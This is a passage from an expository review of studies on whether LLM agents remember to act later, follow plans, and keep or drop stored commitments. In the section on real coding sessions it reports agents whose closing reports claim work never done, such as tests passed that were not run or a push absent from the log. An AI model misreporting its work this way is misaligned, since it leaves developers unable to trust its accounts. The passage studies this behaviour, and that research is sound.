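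A reminder makes people more likely to do something they might have done anyway. In Silva and colleagues' experiment, 37 per cent of the students who had no aid still sent their email on time. An agent that runs only when something starts it won't give a reminder at nine, even if it promised to, unless the model has used a tool call to write the reminder to the scaffold or the user happens to get in touch then. The tool call creates the only state that could produce the later action, so if the agent has anything like an intention to act at nine, it comes from that call.

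The call can hand over different things, as it did for the students. A scheduler can deliver a fixed message by itself, like a scheduled email, or it can start the model, like an alarm, and the model must still recognise what is due and act on it.

### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether models remember to act later. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory, into seven simulated days with 80 steps. At each step the model reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to continue. It may also choose actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. Some tasks are due at a set time and others when an event occurs, such as an appointment slot opening. The clock, the email inbox and nine other sources of information stay hidden unless the model requests them.

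The main score is set-level F1, which compares the actions that the model chose with the actions that were due at each step. TP is the number of due actions it chose, FP the number it chose that were not due (false alarms), and FN the number of due actions it left out, each added up over the week:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If three actions are due and the model picks two of them and nothing else, that step alone would score 80 per cent. If it picks one of them and a decoy, the step would score 40 per cent. A model therefore can't do well by choosing everything or by never acting.

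Liu and Gabriel ran eight models with various aids. One was a to-do ledger listing each task, when it was due and its status, which the model rewrote at every step. Another was a heartbeat, a reminder to check the hidden sources. The reminders came either at a fixed interval or on a schedule that the model could set or switch off.

| Setup | Average F1 (%) | False alarms, all models together | Cross-day tasks done on time (%) | Tasks that need the clock, done on time (%) |
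|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0 | 199 | 44.6 | 46.4 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8 | 134 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| Heartbeat that the model controls | 65.1 | 178 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6 | 422 | 32.1 | 55.2 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 489 | 35.7 | 60.4 |

In the best setup, the eight models averaged 65.1 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 per cent. The abstract gives the average as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent.

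The ledger mainly reduced false alarms, which fell by a third. But the two models that had scored highest without any aid did worse with it. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 78.9 to 74.8 per cent, and Mistral Large from 75.3 to 66.7.

The fall on cross-day tasks is more surprising, because a list ought to help most when the model is told about a task on one day and has to do it on a later one. There were only seven such tasks, and successes fell from 25 to 21 out of 56, which may be chance. The ledger's design could also have caused the fall. The ledger could hold only five items, and it identified each task by its number on the menu, which the simulation reshuffled every day. An entry from Monday could therefore point to the wrong action on Tuesday, a possibility that Liu and Gabriel don't discuss.

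The ledger also stayed in the model's context throughout, so the experiment tested an easier case than one where the agent must reopen a plan file after its context is reset.

### Why a list needs a trigger

The ledger did not help with tasks that needed the clock, even though its instructions told the model to check the time. Over the 640 steps of the eight runs, models with a ledger checked the clock or another hidden source only 118 times. An entry for 11:50 has no effect at that time unless something makes the model check the clock. The simulation made this easier by calling the model at every step. Between sessions, the model runs only if the scaffold calls it.

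Scaffolds have several ways to make an agent act later. One is a cron job, a timer that starts a program at set times. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, a personal agent that people reach through chat apps, uses cron jobs for precise schedules and one-off reminders. For work that can't be scheduled in advance, OpenClaw has a heartbeat, which starts the model at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention.

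According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the scaffold sends the model a message at each heartbeat, by default usually every 30 minutes, telling it to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word and the scaffold discards the reply. The message also tells the model not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", so at the next heartbeat the model isn't supposed to act on a promise it made in conversation unless somebody has put it in the file. The agent can edit the file itself. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces standing instructions that invite the agent to add reminders but tell it to keep the file small, because reading it uses tokens at every heartbeat.

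A heartbeat would probably solve the problem with step 5. If the file says to look for the payments team's email, the agent finds it within half an hour of its arrival. But the agent may have checked a hundred times before then, and each check requires a model call. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, simulated agents that were waiting for something to finish. The cost of repeated checking grew about 165-fold as the waits got longer. The cost stayed flat when the agent registered what it was waiting for on a shared task board, stopped running, and was started again by a message. Their company, Corvic, built the board, but they also report that a plain program watching for the event cost even less.

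Developers therefore use ordinary code for as much of the waiting as possible. OpenClaw can give each item on the checklist its own interval, and if none is due, the code skips the heartbeat without calling the model. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a coding agent's instructions for setting its own wake-up time. The instructions advise against checking an eight-minute test run every 60 seconds, and suggest a long "fallback heartbeat" when another signal should wake the agent first.

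In *HiMe* (2026), a health-monitoring agent turns the user's request into a statistical condition, and code tests the condition against data from a wearable device. The model runs only when the condition holds. This used between 49 and 121 times fewer tokens than running the model on a fixed schedule. Two small models caught more of the planted anomalies this way, and two larger ones caught fewer. These detection rates count only cases where a trigger fired, so they may overstate how well the method works. Grünbaum holds that a standing commitment becomes active again at the right moment. In *HiMe*, the model defines that moment once, and code then detects it and runs the model.

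Heartbeats can also prompt unwanted actions. In PM-Bench, a nudge every 30 minutes gave the best results of the setups in the table on tasks that needed the clock, but it more than doubled false alarms, where the model acted when nothing was due. This happened even though the nudges only suggested sources to check.

Letting the model control the heartbeat avoided most of this, though the average overstates the benefit. Most of the gain came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0 to 71.9 per cent. The other seven gained about 1.5 points on average, and three of them got worse. *CORAL* (2026) gives coding agents similar control. Its scaffold interrupts an agent after every evaluation of its work and asks it to reflect, but the agent can change the interval if it finds this too frequent. This is close to a possibility that Bratman and colleagues had raised, that an agent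 might one day adjust its own rule for when to reopen a plan.

### Pending and ready intentions

Once something has started the model and shown it the list, the model still has to decide which items to act on now. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu et al., 2026) separates three conditions that a to-do list tends not to distinguish. An intention is *pending* while it remains in the store of things still to do, *ready* when the current evidence warrants acting on it, and *issued* when the agent has sent out the action. A pending intention may not be ready, and the agent may not issue a ready one if it has other things to do at that step.

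One example is a user who asks an agent to share some slides once they have been approved. A later discussion of revisions will bring the request to mind because it is about the slides, but the agent shouldn't share them yet. When an approval notice arrives, the intention is ready to be carried out, even if nobody repeats the request.

Ordinary memory systems for agents search for stored text that resembles the current situation, but resemblance is poor evidence that it is time to act. In one PM-Bench run, the agent was supposed to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two of these systems retrieved the memory when related events came up and proposed the call too early. One proposed it again after the user had cancelled it.

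The task lists in coding scaffolds handle readiness only partly. Code can block step 5 until step 4 is complete, but this is enough only if everything step 5 waits for is on the list. The payments team's confirmation isn't, so in these systems the model has to read the team's email and judge whether "we should be done with it by Friday" counts as a confirmation.

Bei and colleagues built a memory system around the distinction. It stores each pending intention with links to the messages that support it, and has the model decide at each step whether to act, look for more information or wait. On PM-Bench, five models, all older than the current generation, scored between 70 and 76 per cent with this system and between 42 and 52 per cent with no memory system. A rival system that sends the acting model selective reminders came fairly close, and scored higher with one of the five models. For two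 of the models, feedback on earlier simulated days also raised the scores of Bei and colleagues' system, and the rival systems didn't get this feedback.

They then used two Claude models to test the system with parts of it switched off. Discarding pending intentions whenever a new event arrived lowered performance by only about two points, perhaps because the model could still find the earlier instructions in its context. With the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered performance by more than eight points and more than doubled the false alarm rate. In this test, at least, having the right evidence for judging whether to act mattered more than keeping the list of pending intentions.

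The system removes a one-off intention from the store once the agent has issued the action, because otherwise the agent is more likely to repeat the action. Bei and colleagues point out that issuing an action doesn't show that it achieved what the user wanted. Hunt and colleagues found the same gap in 16 real jobs that agents delegated through their board. Three of the jobs failed, and the board listed all three as done.

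## Whether agents follow the plans they write or are given

A scaffold can start an agent on time and show it the right step, but the agent may still do something else. An intention controls what a person does, as when Grünbaum's furniture-builder goes back to work after lunch, but a plan in the context window is only text. The model reads it together with the user's request, file contents and the latest error message, and may give any of these more weight. Researchers test whether the plan controls the agent's actions, or is advice the agent follows only some of the time, by comparing plans with the log of tool calls, which the scaffold records without the model's help.

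### A plan from the scaffold's authors

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, ran the largest controlled test. They used SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing reported bugs in open-source software. Its standing instructions give the model a four-phase plan: navigate the code to find the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a new test that fails, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The scaffold does not enforce this plan. The researchers tested four models with seven versions of the plan and with no plan, collecting 21,120 runs in total.

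The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters. All four are well behind today's best, so their rates of success and of following the plan are weak evidence of what a current model would do. The experiment is more useful for showing the effects of changing only the plan.

To score a run, a program labels each action with the phase it belongs to. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the program. The score then combines three fractions. Coverage is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once. Order is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity falls when the agent does something of a kind that the plan doesn't mention. It is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different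 phases found in the plan and the run together. Compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent spent its first four steps writing and rewriting a test to reproduce the bug, and began to look through the code only at step 5. It first edited the code at step 8 and started validating at step 10, but its patch didn't fix the bug. All four phases occurred and no others did, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. The phases, listed in the plan's order, first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Three of these are in sequence if the 5 is removed, so order is 3/4, and compliance is (1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

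Another run went straight from navigation to patching and then stopped. Its coverage and order are both 2/4, because a missing phase counts against each, and its compliance is about 0.63. A score below 1 does not always indicate a fault. An agent that completed all four phases in order and also ran the project's existing tests would score about 0.93, even though running those tests is good practice.

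When the researchers removed the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they still went through most of the phases. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, which mostly just found the file and patched it. Yet the DeepSeek models had followed the plan less closely when they had it. A plan can evidently help an agent that doesn't follow it phase by phase, perhaps by keeping it from submitting its first idea.

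A defective plan could produce worse results than no plan. When Liu and colleagues deleted the reproduction phase and left the other three, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less often than they had with no plan, and fixed notably fewer bugs. This is the study's clearest sign that the text controlled what the agents did, since omitting a line from the plan suppressed a useful step they would otherwise have taken. Deleting the validation phase hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it no longer caught its own wrong patches. DeepSeek-R1 did worst with shortened plans, but for a different reason. Without the reproduction phase, it wrote its tool calls as plain text on 349 of the 497 bugs, and the scaffold couldn't run them.

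Even the standard plan sometimes prevented a fix. GPT-5 mini failed to fix 34 bugs with the plan but fixed them without it. Most of these were luck, since only four remained after the researchers excluded bugs on which repeated runs with the standard plan gave different results. In the cases they read closely, the model followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug first, wrote a faulty test, and then spent the run trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, it went straight to the right patch. The researchers find this alarming as well as interesting, because a model that can do this may have seen the fix during training.

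They also had the scaffold put the standard plan back into the context every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, and the gain held up on the bugs with stable results. One would expect this from Anthropic's account of context rot. Yet compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. The compliance score counts only the first occurrence of each phase, so it wouldn't change if an agent got off track mid-phase and a reminder brought it back. The researchers report that the reminders stopped agents from doing things like exploring unrelated folders.

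The people who wrote the scaffold chose the four phases, so models that followed or skipped them were responding to an instruction rather than keeping or abandoning a decision of their own. The study measures how strongly text in the context steers an agent, which also matters for stored plans, but it doesn't test whether agents stand by their own decisions.

### Workflows learned in training

In runs without a plan, Devstral-small usually navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order, with some extra actions in between. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on workflows they learned in training.

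This makes good compliance hard to interpret. A model whose habits match the plan will appear to follow it whether or not the plan has any effect. Only a plan that conflicts with those habits can show whether it has an effect, so the researchers told the models to patch first and reproduce the bug afterward. Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway. DeepSeek-V3, which seldom reproduced bugs, often went straight from navigation to patching, as instructed, and its success rate hardly changed. The researchers also tried having the agent run the existing tests before anything else. DeepSeek-V3 did worse with this plan, probably because the long test output led it to work on fixing the test environment.

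GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on hard bugs than on easy ones. On easy bugs, where the bug report often includes the fault's location, it skipped the reproduction step. Because it fails more often on hard bugs, its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, although the difference could be due to chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan more closely than failed ones.

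Habit still affects how well stronger models follow instructions. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested how well 12 models followed rules in coding tasks. They included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are newer and far more capable than the models above, though both companies have since released better ones. All 12 did worse on rules that went against their default behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 85.9 per cent of all rules but 78.6 per cent of those that went against its defaults, and the average gap across the models was 5.8 percentage points. Another model helped decide most of the verdicts on compliance. The study tested rules rather than plans, but models are probably also less likely to follow a step in a plan when it goes against their habits.

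People also fail to follow their plans. A man who means to stop at the pharmacy on his way home may drive past it because he drives that road every day. Nobody would conclude that he never intended to stop. He would be annoyed when he noticed, and might turn the car around.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

An agent's own plan resembles an intention more than a procedure it is given does. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had the model choose one of four planning modes and write a plan for the task. A predefined plan is fixed from the start, while a sequential plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each one. A hierarchical plan splits the task into sub-goals, and a search plan consists of several alternatives.

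In one condition, the plan then went into the context of an ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. In another, code sent the task to a program built for the chosen mode, and that program determined which step came next. The models were Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, all open-weight models from 2026. They are newer than the models in Liu and colleagues' study but also well short of today's best.

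A rule-based checker compared each plan with the actions that followed. It counted a plan as kept only if it could match every checkable step to an action in the declared order, but other actions were allowed in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that kept the plan when the plan was only in the context. Each cell shows the lowest and highest percentages among the three models.

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
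|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
| WebArena (using websites) | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

Between 12.1 and 67.9 per cent of runs kept to their plan, depending on the model and the tasks. The abstract's range of 22 to 45 per cent leaves out WebArena and is too high for Gemma on SWE-bench.

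Agents followed longer plans less often in almost every case, partly because a single missed step counted as failing the whole plan. An agent that carried out each step in the right order 80 per cent of the time would follow about 33 per cent of its five-step plans and 13 per cent of its nine-step plans. Each run was also limited to 24 actions, which left less room for long plans. On ALFWorld, the rate fell more steeply with plan length than this calculation alone would suggest.

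The percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71, only moderately more than expected by chance, and the checker agreed with each of them about as well. Even someone who reads every action often can't tell clearly whether an agent has kept to a plan.

An agent can fail to complete a plan without rejecting it, as one ALFWorld run shows. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can, and its plan covered finding the tomato in the fridge or on the countertop. It looked in the fridge, found the tomato on the countertop, and took it to the microwave. It then opened, closed and used the microwave over and over, took the tomato out, heated it again and examined it, but never reached the garbage can. The checker can record only that the last step is missing, although from the log the agent seems to have been stuck on the heating step.

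Enforcing the plan in code raised success, sometimes by a lot. These are the percentages of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed:

| Tasks | No plan | Plan in the context only | Code enforces the mode the model chose | Code enforces the best single mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
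| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |

Oota and colleagues stress the rise in success from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench, which they got by applying one mode to every task and picking the mode that turned out best. When the code enforced the model's own choice of mode, success was lower, at 72.1 per cent on ALFWorld and 41.5 per cent on SWE-bench, and on WebArena enforcement made no real difference.

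The search mode also gets several attempts at each task, since the code runs three or four plans from a fresh start and a model picks the best result. The extra attempts don't account for all of its lead, because three runs without a plan, judged the same way, still scored 12 to 38 points below search on ALFWorld, depending on the model. The hierarchical mode, which doesn't run competing plans, reached 84 per cent on ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

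The first two columns of the table are the more informative ones about stored plans. Having the model write a plan and keeping it in context raised the score by four points on ALFWorld and lowered it by about two on both SWE-bench and Mind2Web. Agents with a plan they had written minutes earlier therefore did about as well as agents with none, even though the plans were decent. A judge model gave the ALFWorld plans an average of 2.84 out of 3, as high as for any of the enforced modes.

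The plans may not have been decisions to begin with, so the models may not have failed to carry out their own decisions. The prompt required the model to choose a mode and write a plan, so it would have produced one whether or not the task called for it. Oota and colleagues compared the models' choices of mode with the same choices shuffled among the tasks, and found no reliable sign that the real choices suited the tasks any better. A student who must hand in an outline before writing an essay may likewise produce a sensible one and then ignore it.

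Enforcing a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish it. The program for hierarchical plans takes the steps in order and skips none, but the agent can still run out of actions. On ALFWorld, the agent completed every step of such plans in only 30 to 41 per cent of tasks. Because the code set the order, these runs also don't show that the model itself had become any more likely to stick to a plan, which matters for whose commitment the plan expresses.

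### What happens in real sessions

Benchmarks set the task and often require a plan, whereas in ordinary work an agent plans when it or its user sees a reason to. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyses 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in total. Claude Code accounts for 82.9 per cent of the sessions. The sessions involve fifteen model versions, mostly Claude models, but the analysis doesn't compare versions, so it can't show whether stronger models stick to their plans better. The dataset first appeared in April 2026, and most of the sessions probably predate today's best models.

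Both a stated plan and a log were available for 2,646 sessions. In these, agents abandoned 27.7 per cent of their stated steps on average. Behind that figure is a coarse measure. The researchers sorted everything into six types of action: reading, writing, executing, using the network, managing tasks or other agents, and anything else. They then compared the sequence of types in the plan, P, with the sequence in the log, L:

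divergence = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence of P and L) / (length of P)

If an agent says it will read the settings, update a function and run the tests, its plan is the sequence "read, write, execute". If it then reads the settings, runs a command and edits the function, the longest sequence shared by the plan and the log has two items, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Average divergence across the sessions was 0.36. Abandonment is the share of planned action types that never occurred, so it is zero in this example.

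An agent could also read the wrong file, edit an unrelated function and run a text search, and still score as having followed the plan perfectly. The typical session had 59 actions and only six planned steps, and a long log will contain many short sequences by chance. Both facts suggest that the real departures were larger than measured. But the researchers used a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract plans from the agents' prose, and 33 of the 171 extracted steps they checked weren't in the text. Steps that nobody planned can easily count as abandoned, which would overstate the departures.

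What counts as the plan is also uncertain. In 535 sessions the agent both used a task-list tool and described its plans in prose, and the two agreed poorly, with an average F1 of 0.275 out of 1. The researchers explain that agents tend to write the list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose later, after reading some code, when they describe only the next few steps.

Bratman's theory would predict roughly this for partial plans. Someone with "migrate the tests" on her list will later decide to open the settings file and rename some imports, which are means to that item even though they look nothing like it. If she then finds that the imports need no renaming, she drops that small step and keeps the larger one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled both kinds of plan, so their 27.7 per cent doesn't distinguish an agent that gave up on the job from one that changed its mind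 about which file to open first.

To assess whether the departures did harm, the researchers looked at whether developers later changed or removed lines that the agent had written. They found no link with divergence (odds ratio 1.00, 95 per cent interval 0.74 to 1.35). They treat this as good evidence of no effect, though the interval is also consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. Later edits are also an imperfect sign of trouble, since developers rewrite good code when their needs change and don't fix bad code they haven't noticed.

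### Reports that lean toward the plan

Most developers rely on the agent's closing report as their record of the work, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the average report mentioned only about one action in eleven. Some reports also included results that nothing in the log supported. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files without running them. In another, it reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, but the log contains no push.

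They also tested whether a report resembles the plan more than the log. They measured how much of the report's sequence of action types appears in the plan and in the log, then subtracted the log figure from the plan figure, so a positive result means the report is closer to the plan. The median across all sessions was zero, but the result rose as execution diverged from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). Where execution had diverged furthest, reports tended to match the abandoned plan better than the log.

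Part of this rise follows from how the researchers defined the two measures. When divergence is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and the result can't be positive whatever the agent wrote. The more the agent departs from the plan, the higher the result can go. The researchers controlled for length, but that doesn't remove this limit. The drift in the most divergent sessions may still be real, but the correlation overstates it.

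If it is real, it matters for any plan that has to last beyond a session, because a progress file is also the agent's own account of its work. An agent that meant to run the billing tests, ran something else, and recorded "tests run" would leave the next session with a plan that looks further along than it is.

### Plans as resources for action

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich present their results as a test of an old dispute. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied how people used a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had assumed that users follow plans, and that a machine can understand what users do by working out which plan they are following. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) argues that this assumption misunderstands what plans are for.

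Suchman opens by comparing two navigators, an example she takes from earlier anthropologists. A European navigator charts a course before he sails and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets out with an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman claims that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, and that the European's plan merely gives him a ready account of his voyage.

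On this view, people use plans as resources for thinking about what to do or explaining what they did. Plans are vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and their vagueness is useful. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will have it in front of her. The map doesn't move her along the road, and she has to work out how it corresponds to what she sees. Afterward, people describe what they did as if it had followed the plan, and leave out the improvising.

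Suchman's opponents held that plans do control action and that deviations from them are exceptions. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, made the fullest reply. In an example from the 1987 book version of Suchman's study, a canoeist plans a route through some rapids, then abandons the plan and relies on her skills once she is in the water. Vera and Simon answer that a canoeist who expected to abandon her plan would be foolish to set out. They add that Suchman's idea of a plan is too narrow, because most plans are strategies for choosing each action based on current information, rather than fixed sequences of actions. A good plan for the rapids includes ways of recovering when the canoe goes off course.

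The session data fit Suchman's description, and they fit Vera and Simon's account almost as well. Agents routinely departed from their plans, with no detectable penalty, and some of their reports read as though they had followed them. But if the real plan is a strategy for responding to events, a written list of six steps only summarizes it, and the log will differ from the list even when the agent follows the strategy exactly. Counting mismatches between the list and the log therefore can't decide between the two views. The dispute was also about how people act, which agents' behaviour can't settle.

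Experiments that change the plan are more informative, at least about agents. Deleting the reproduction phase made two models reproduce bugs less often, so the written plan helped cause what they did and wasn't just a way of talking about it. Devstral-small's habit of reproducing the bug first, whatever the plan's order, shows that the plan was only one of several causes. Suchman could accept both findings, since a map also influences where a traveller goes. They count against a stronger claim that Vera and Simon attribute to her, that plans have no causal relation to actions.

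Oota and colleagues' enforced modes are closer to the view Suchman attacked, in which a plan is a program that controls the order of operations. On simulated household chores, such programs worked far better than a plan used as a resource, at least with fairly weak models. Models that are poor at using a plan as a resource have more to gain from code that executes it.

### Departing from a plan while keeping the intention

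An agent can skip a planned step and still intend the goal that the step was meant to serve. The navigator from Truk had no set course, yet he clearly intended to reach the island. In the invented migration project, the file contains an instruction to check the exchange rates because refunds_test is one cent off. In the new session, the agent might read the failing test, see that the expected amount is out of date, and correct it without checking the exchange rates. This could lower its score on any of the measures above, even though it did what the note was meant to achieve.

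An agent can follow every step of a plan and still lose sight of what the steps are for. *AgentLens* (2026), which collected written reviews of coding agents' work, found that GPT-5.5 was better at following a task's explicit procedure, such as respecting the boundaries between steps and waiting for the user to confirm, while Claude Opus 4.7 was better at preserving the task's purpose. Reviewers more often faulted GPT-5.5 for problems such as marking a task as done without having reproduced the failure.

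So the same gap between plan and action in a log may have different causes. The agent may have found a better way to the same end, slipped into a habit from training, like the driver who passes the pharmacy, or got stuck, like the agent with the tomato. It may also have lost track of the plan among the error messages, or switched to something else altogether. Only the last looks like giving up an intention. The agent might have had good grounds for switching, but that is a separate matter from whether it followed the plan.

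The agent's next actions can help separate these cases. An agent that still intends to migrate the tests should try another way if the first one fails, and should return to the job after an interruption. If it departs from the stored plan, it should also correct the plan, because the next session will start from that file. The Codex template covers part of this by requiring a log with the reason for every decision. Given how often agents' reports claimed work the agents hadn't done, a developer would be wise to check the logged reasons against the tool calls.

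## When a stored plan is kept, revised or dropped

A programmer who has agreed to remove an old testing tool shouldn't give up because the job is dull, but she should stop if her manager decides to keep the tool. Under Bratman's norm of stability, she should resist reopening the plan, but the norm doesn't specify exactly when she should drop it. An agent that works from a plan in a file needs both this resistance and conditions for dropping the plan, and it can have one without the other.

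### Three grounds for dropping a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, described how committed an agent is by stating when it can drop its goals. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the central definition in slightly different form. An agent has a *persistent goal* p, relative to a reason q, when

- it believes that p is not yet true,
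- it wants p to become true at some point, and
- it goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q is false.

Without q, the agent is "fanatically" committed and gives up p only once p is achieved or impossible. In practice, q is often a larger goal that p serves. An intention is a persistent goal to have done something while believing throughout that one was doing it. If an agent accidentally deleted the old tool while clearing out a folder, it would have nothing left to do, but it wouldn't have carried out an intention to remove the tool.

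Suppose step 5 of the migration plan is still to remove the old tool, and the user writes that the company will keep it for another year. The tool is still installed and one command would remove it, so the agent can't drop the step as achieved or impossible. It can drop the step only because the reason for it has lapsed, since the agent wanted the tool gone because the user did. A fanatically committed agent would uninstall the tool anyway, because it drops a step only when the step is achieved or impossible.

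Whether the agent should stop depends heavily on how the reason is worded. If its reason is that nobody uses the old tool any more, it should stop when it finds a script that still calls the tool, even if the user has said nothing. If the reason is that the user likes a tidy codebase, that probably remains true after the user's message, and the agent would carry on. The definition also refers to the agent's beliefs, which may be false. An agent that wrongly believes it has run the tests satisfies the condition for stopping and leaves the work undone. Some of the coding agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions wrongly reported that they had run the tests.

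The definition does not let an agent drop a goal because it now requires too many resources or gets in the way of something more important. Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it would be better to give agents changing priorities, so that they could drop a goal that conflicts with a higher-priority one.

### What a task list leaves out

The line "5. remove the old tool, pending" records the goal and the fact that nobody has achieved it. It doesn't record the reason for the goal, so a later session can't tell from the line whether that reason still holds. If a message from the user makes the step unnecessary and the model doesn't update the file, the next session will still find the step listed as pending. A "deleted" status would help only after some session had worked out that the step should be dropped.

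*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares current agents with ten older cognitive architectures, which are designs for how an agent organises its memory, choices and actions. Its judgments are provisional and were made by a single coder. One of the agents it covers, Devil's Advocate, reflects on its plan before and after acting and can backtrack or change strategy. Fan and Lan concluded that it lacks a durable intention that governs what it does next, and explicit rules for continuing, suspending or abandoning one. New evidence can change its plan, but no fixed rule determines which changes go too far. In agents with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, including the one that Lawton and colleagues built, they found that commitments do continue to control what the agent does, but they found no procedure for reconsidering a commitment that would work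 across domains.

They propose that an agent should store its goal together with the rationale, the plan, the condition for continuing, the events that should trigger reconsideration, and the authority to make changes. For step 5, such a record might look like this invented one:

```
5. remove the old tool         pending
   why: the user wants to maintain one testing tool, not two
   start when: the payments team confirms it no longer needs the old tool
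   reconsider if: another program still calls it, or the request changes
   who can cancel: the user
```

This would be enough for a new session to recognise the user's message as a reason to drop the step. But the extra lines have no effect by themselves. Fan and Lan distinguish an agent that stores an intention from one whose actions change in response to a trigger. Either the model has to detect that another program calls the tool and act on the line, or the scaffold has to search for such calls and halt the step. Likewise, OpenAI's plan template for Codex requires the agent to log a reason for every decision, but logging a reason doesn't check whether it is still true.

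### Removing the commitment store

If a stored plan holds an agent to its decisions, removing the plan should make the agent abandon them. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports a test of this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In the scaffold, language models propose goals, hypotheses and actions, and ordinary code accepts or rejects them. The code also compiles a plan, called the commitment store, which the component that chooses actions consults at each step.

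A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target. The abandonment score was 0.00 with the store on. Turning off only the store raised it to 1.00, in runs with up to 394 scored steps. Turning off a different component, which repeatedly shows the model each goal next to the objects it concerns, left the score at 0.00.

The evidence is thin because the comparison comes from one game with three runs in each setup. One of the three runs without the store had no plan to score against, so the 1.00 comes from two runs. None of the project's 52 runs completed a level, and Arjmandi's simpler comparison agents did no better. He reports this prominently and claims only to have found a mechanism. But it makes the 0.00 less clearly a strength, since sticking to a plan that never completes a level may not be a good thing.

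In every run, the code works out the plan that the full system would have adopted and hides it from the agent. Arjmandi checked that the model's input was identical, byte for byte, whether or not the code did this, so the measurement did not affect the agent. The agent without a plan therefore scored 1.00 for departing from a plan it had never seen, which does not show that it abandoned one. The extreme score fits this reading, because an agent that was gradually abandoning its own plan would presumably still follow it some of the time.

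The score of 0.00 has a similar problem. Arjmandi describes the store as executed by code, independently of what the model attends to, so perfect adherence may reflect the code as much as the model, as it did when Oota and colleagues had programs enforce the order of steps.

The experiment does show that the store gave the agent guidance it would otherwise have lacked, since the model didn't come up with the same plan on its own. To test for commitment, researchers could let the agent adopt a plan and start carrying it out, then remove the store halfway through. An agent that had only been reading instructions should lose track of the plan at once, while a committed agent should try to finish, at least while its context still showed what it had decided.

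### Drift that passes from one agent to another

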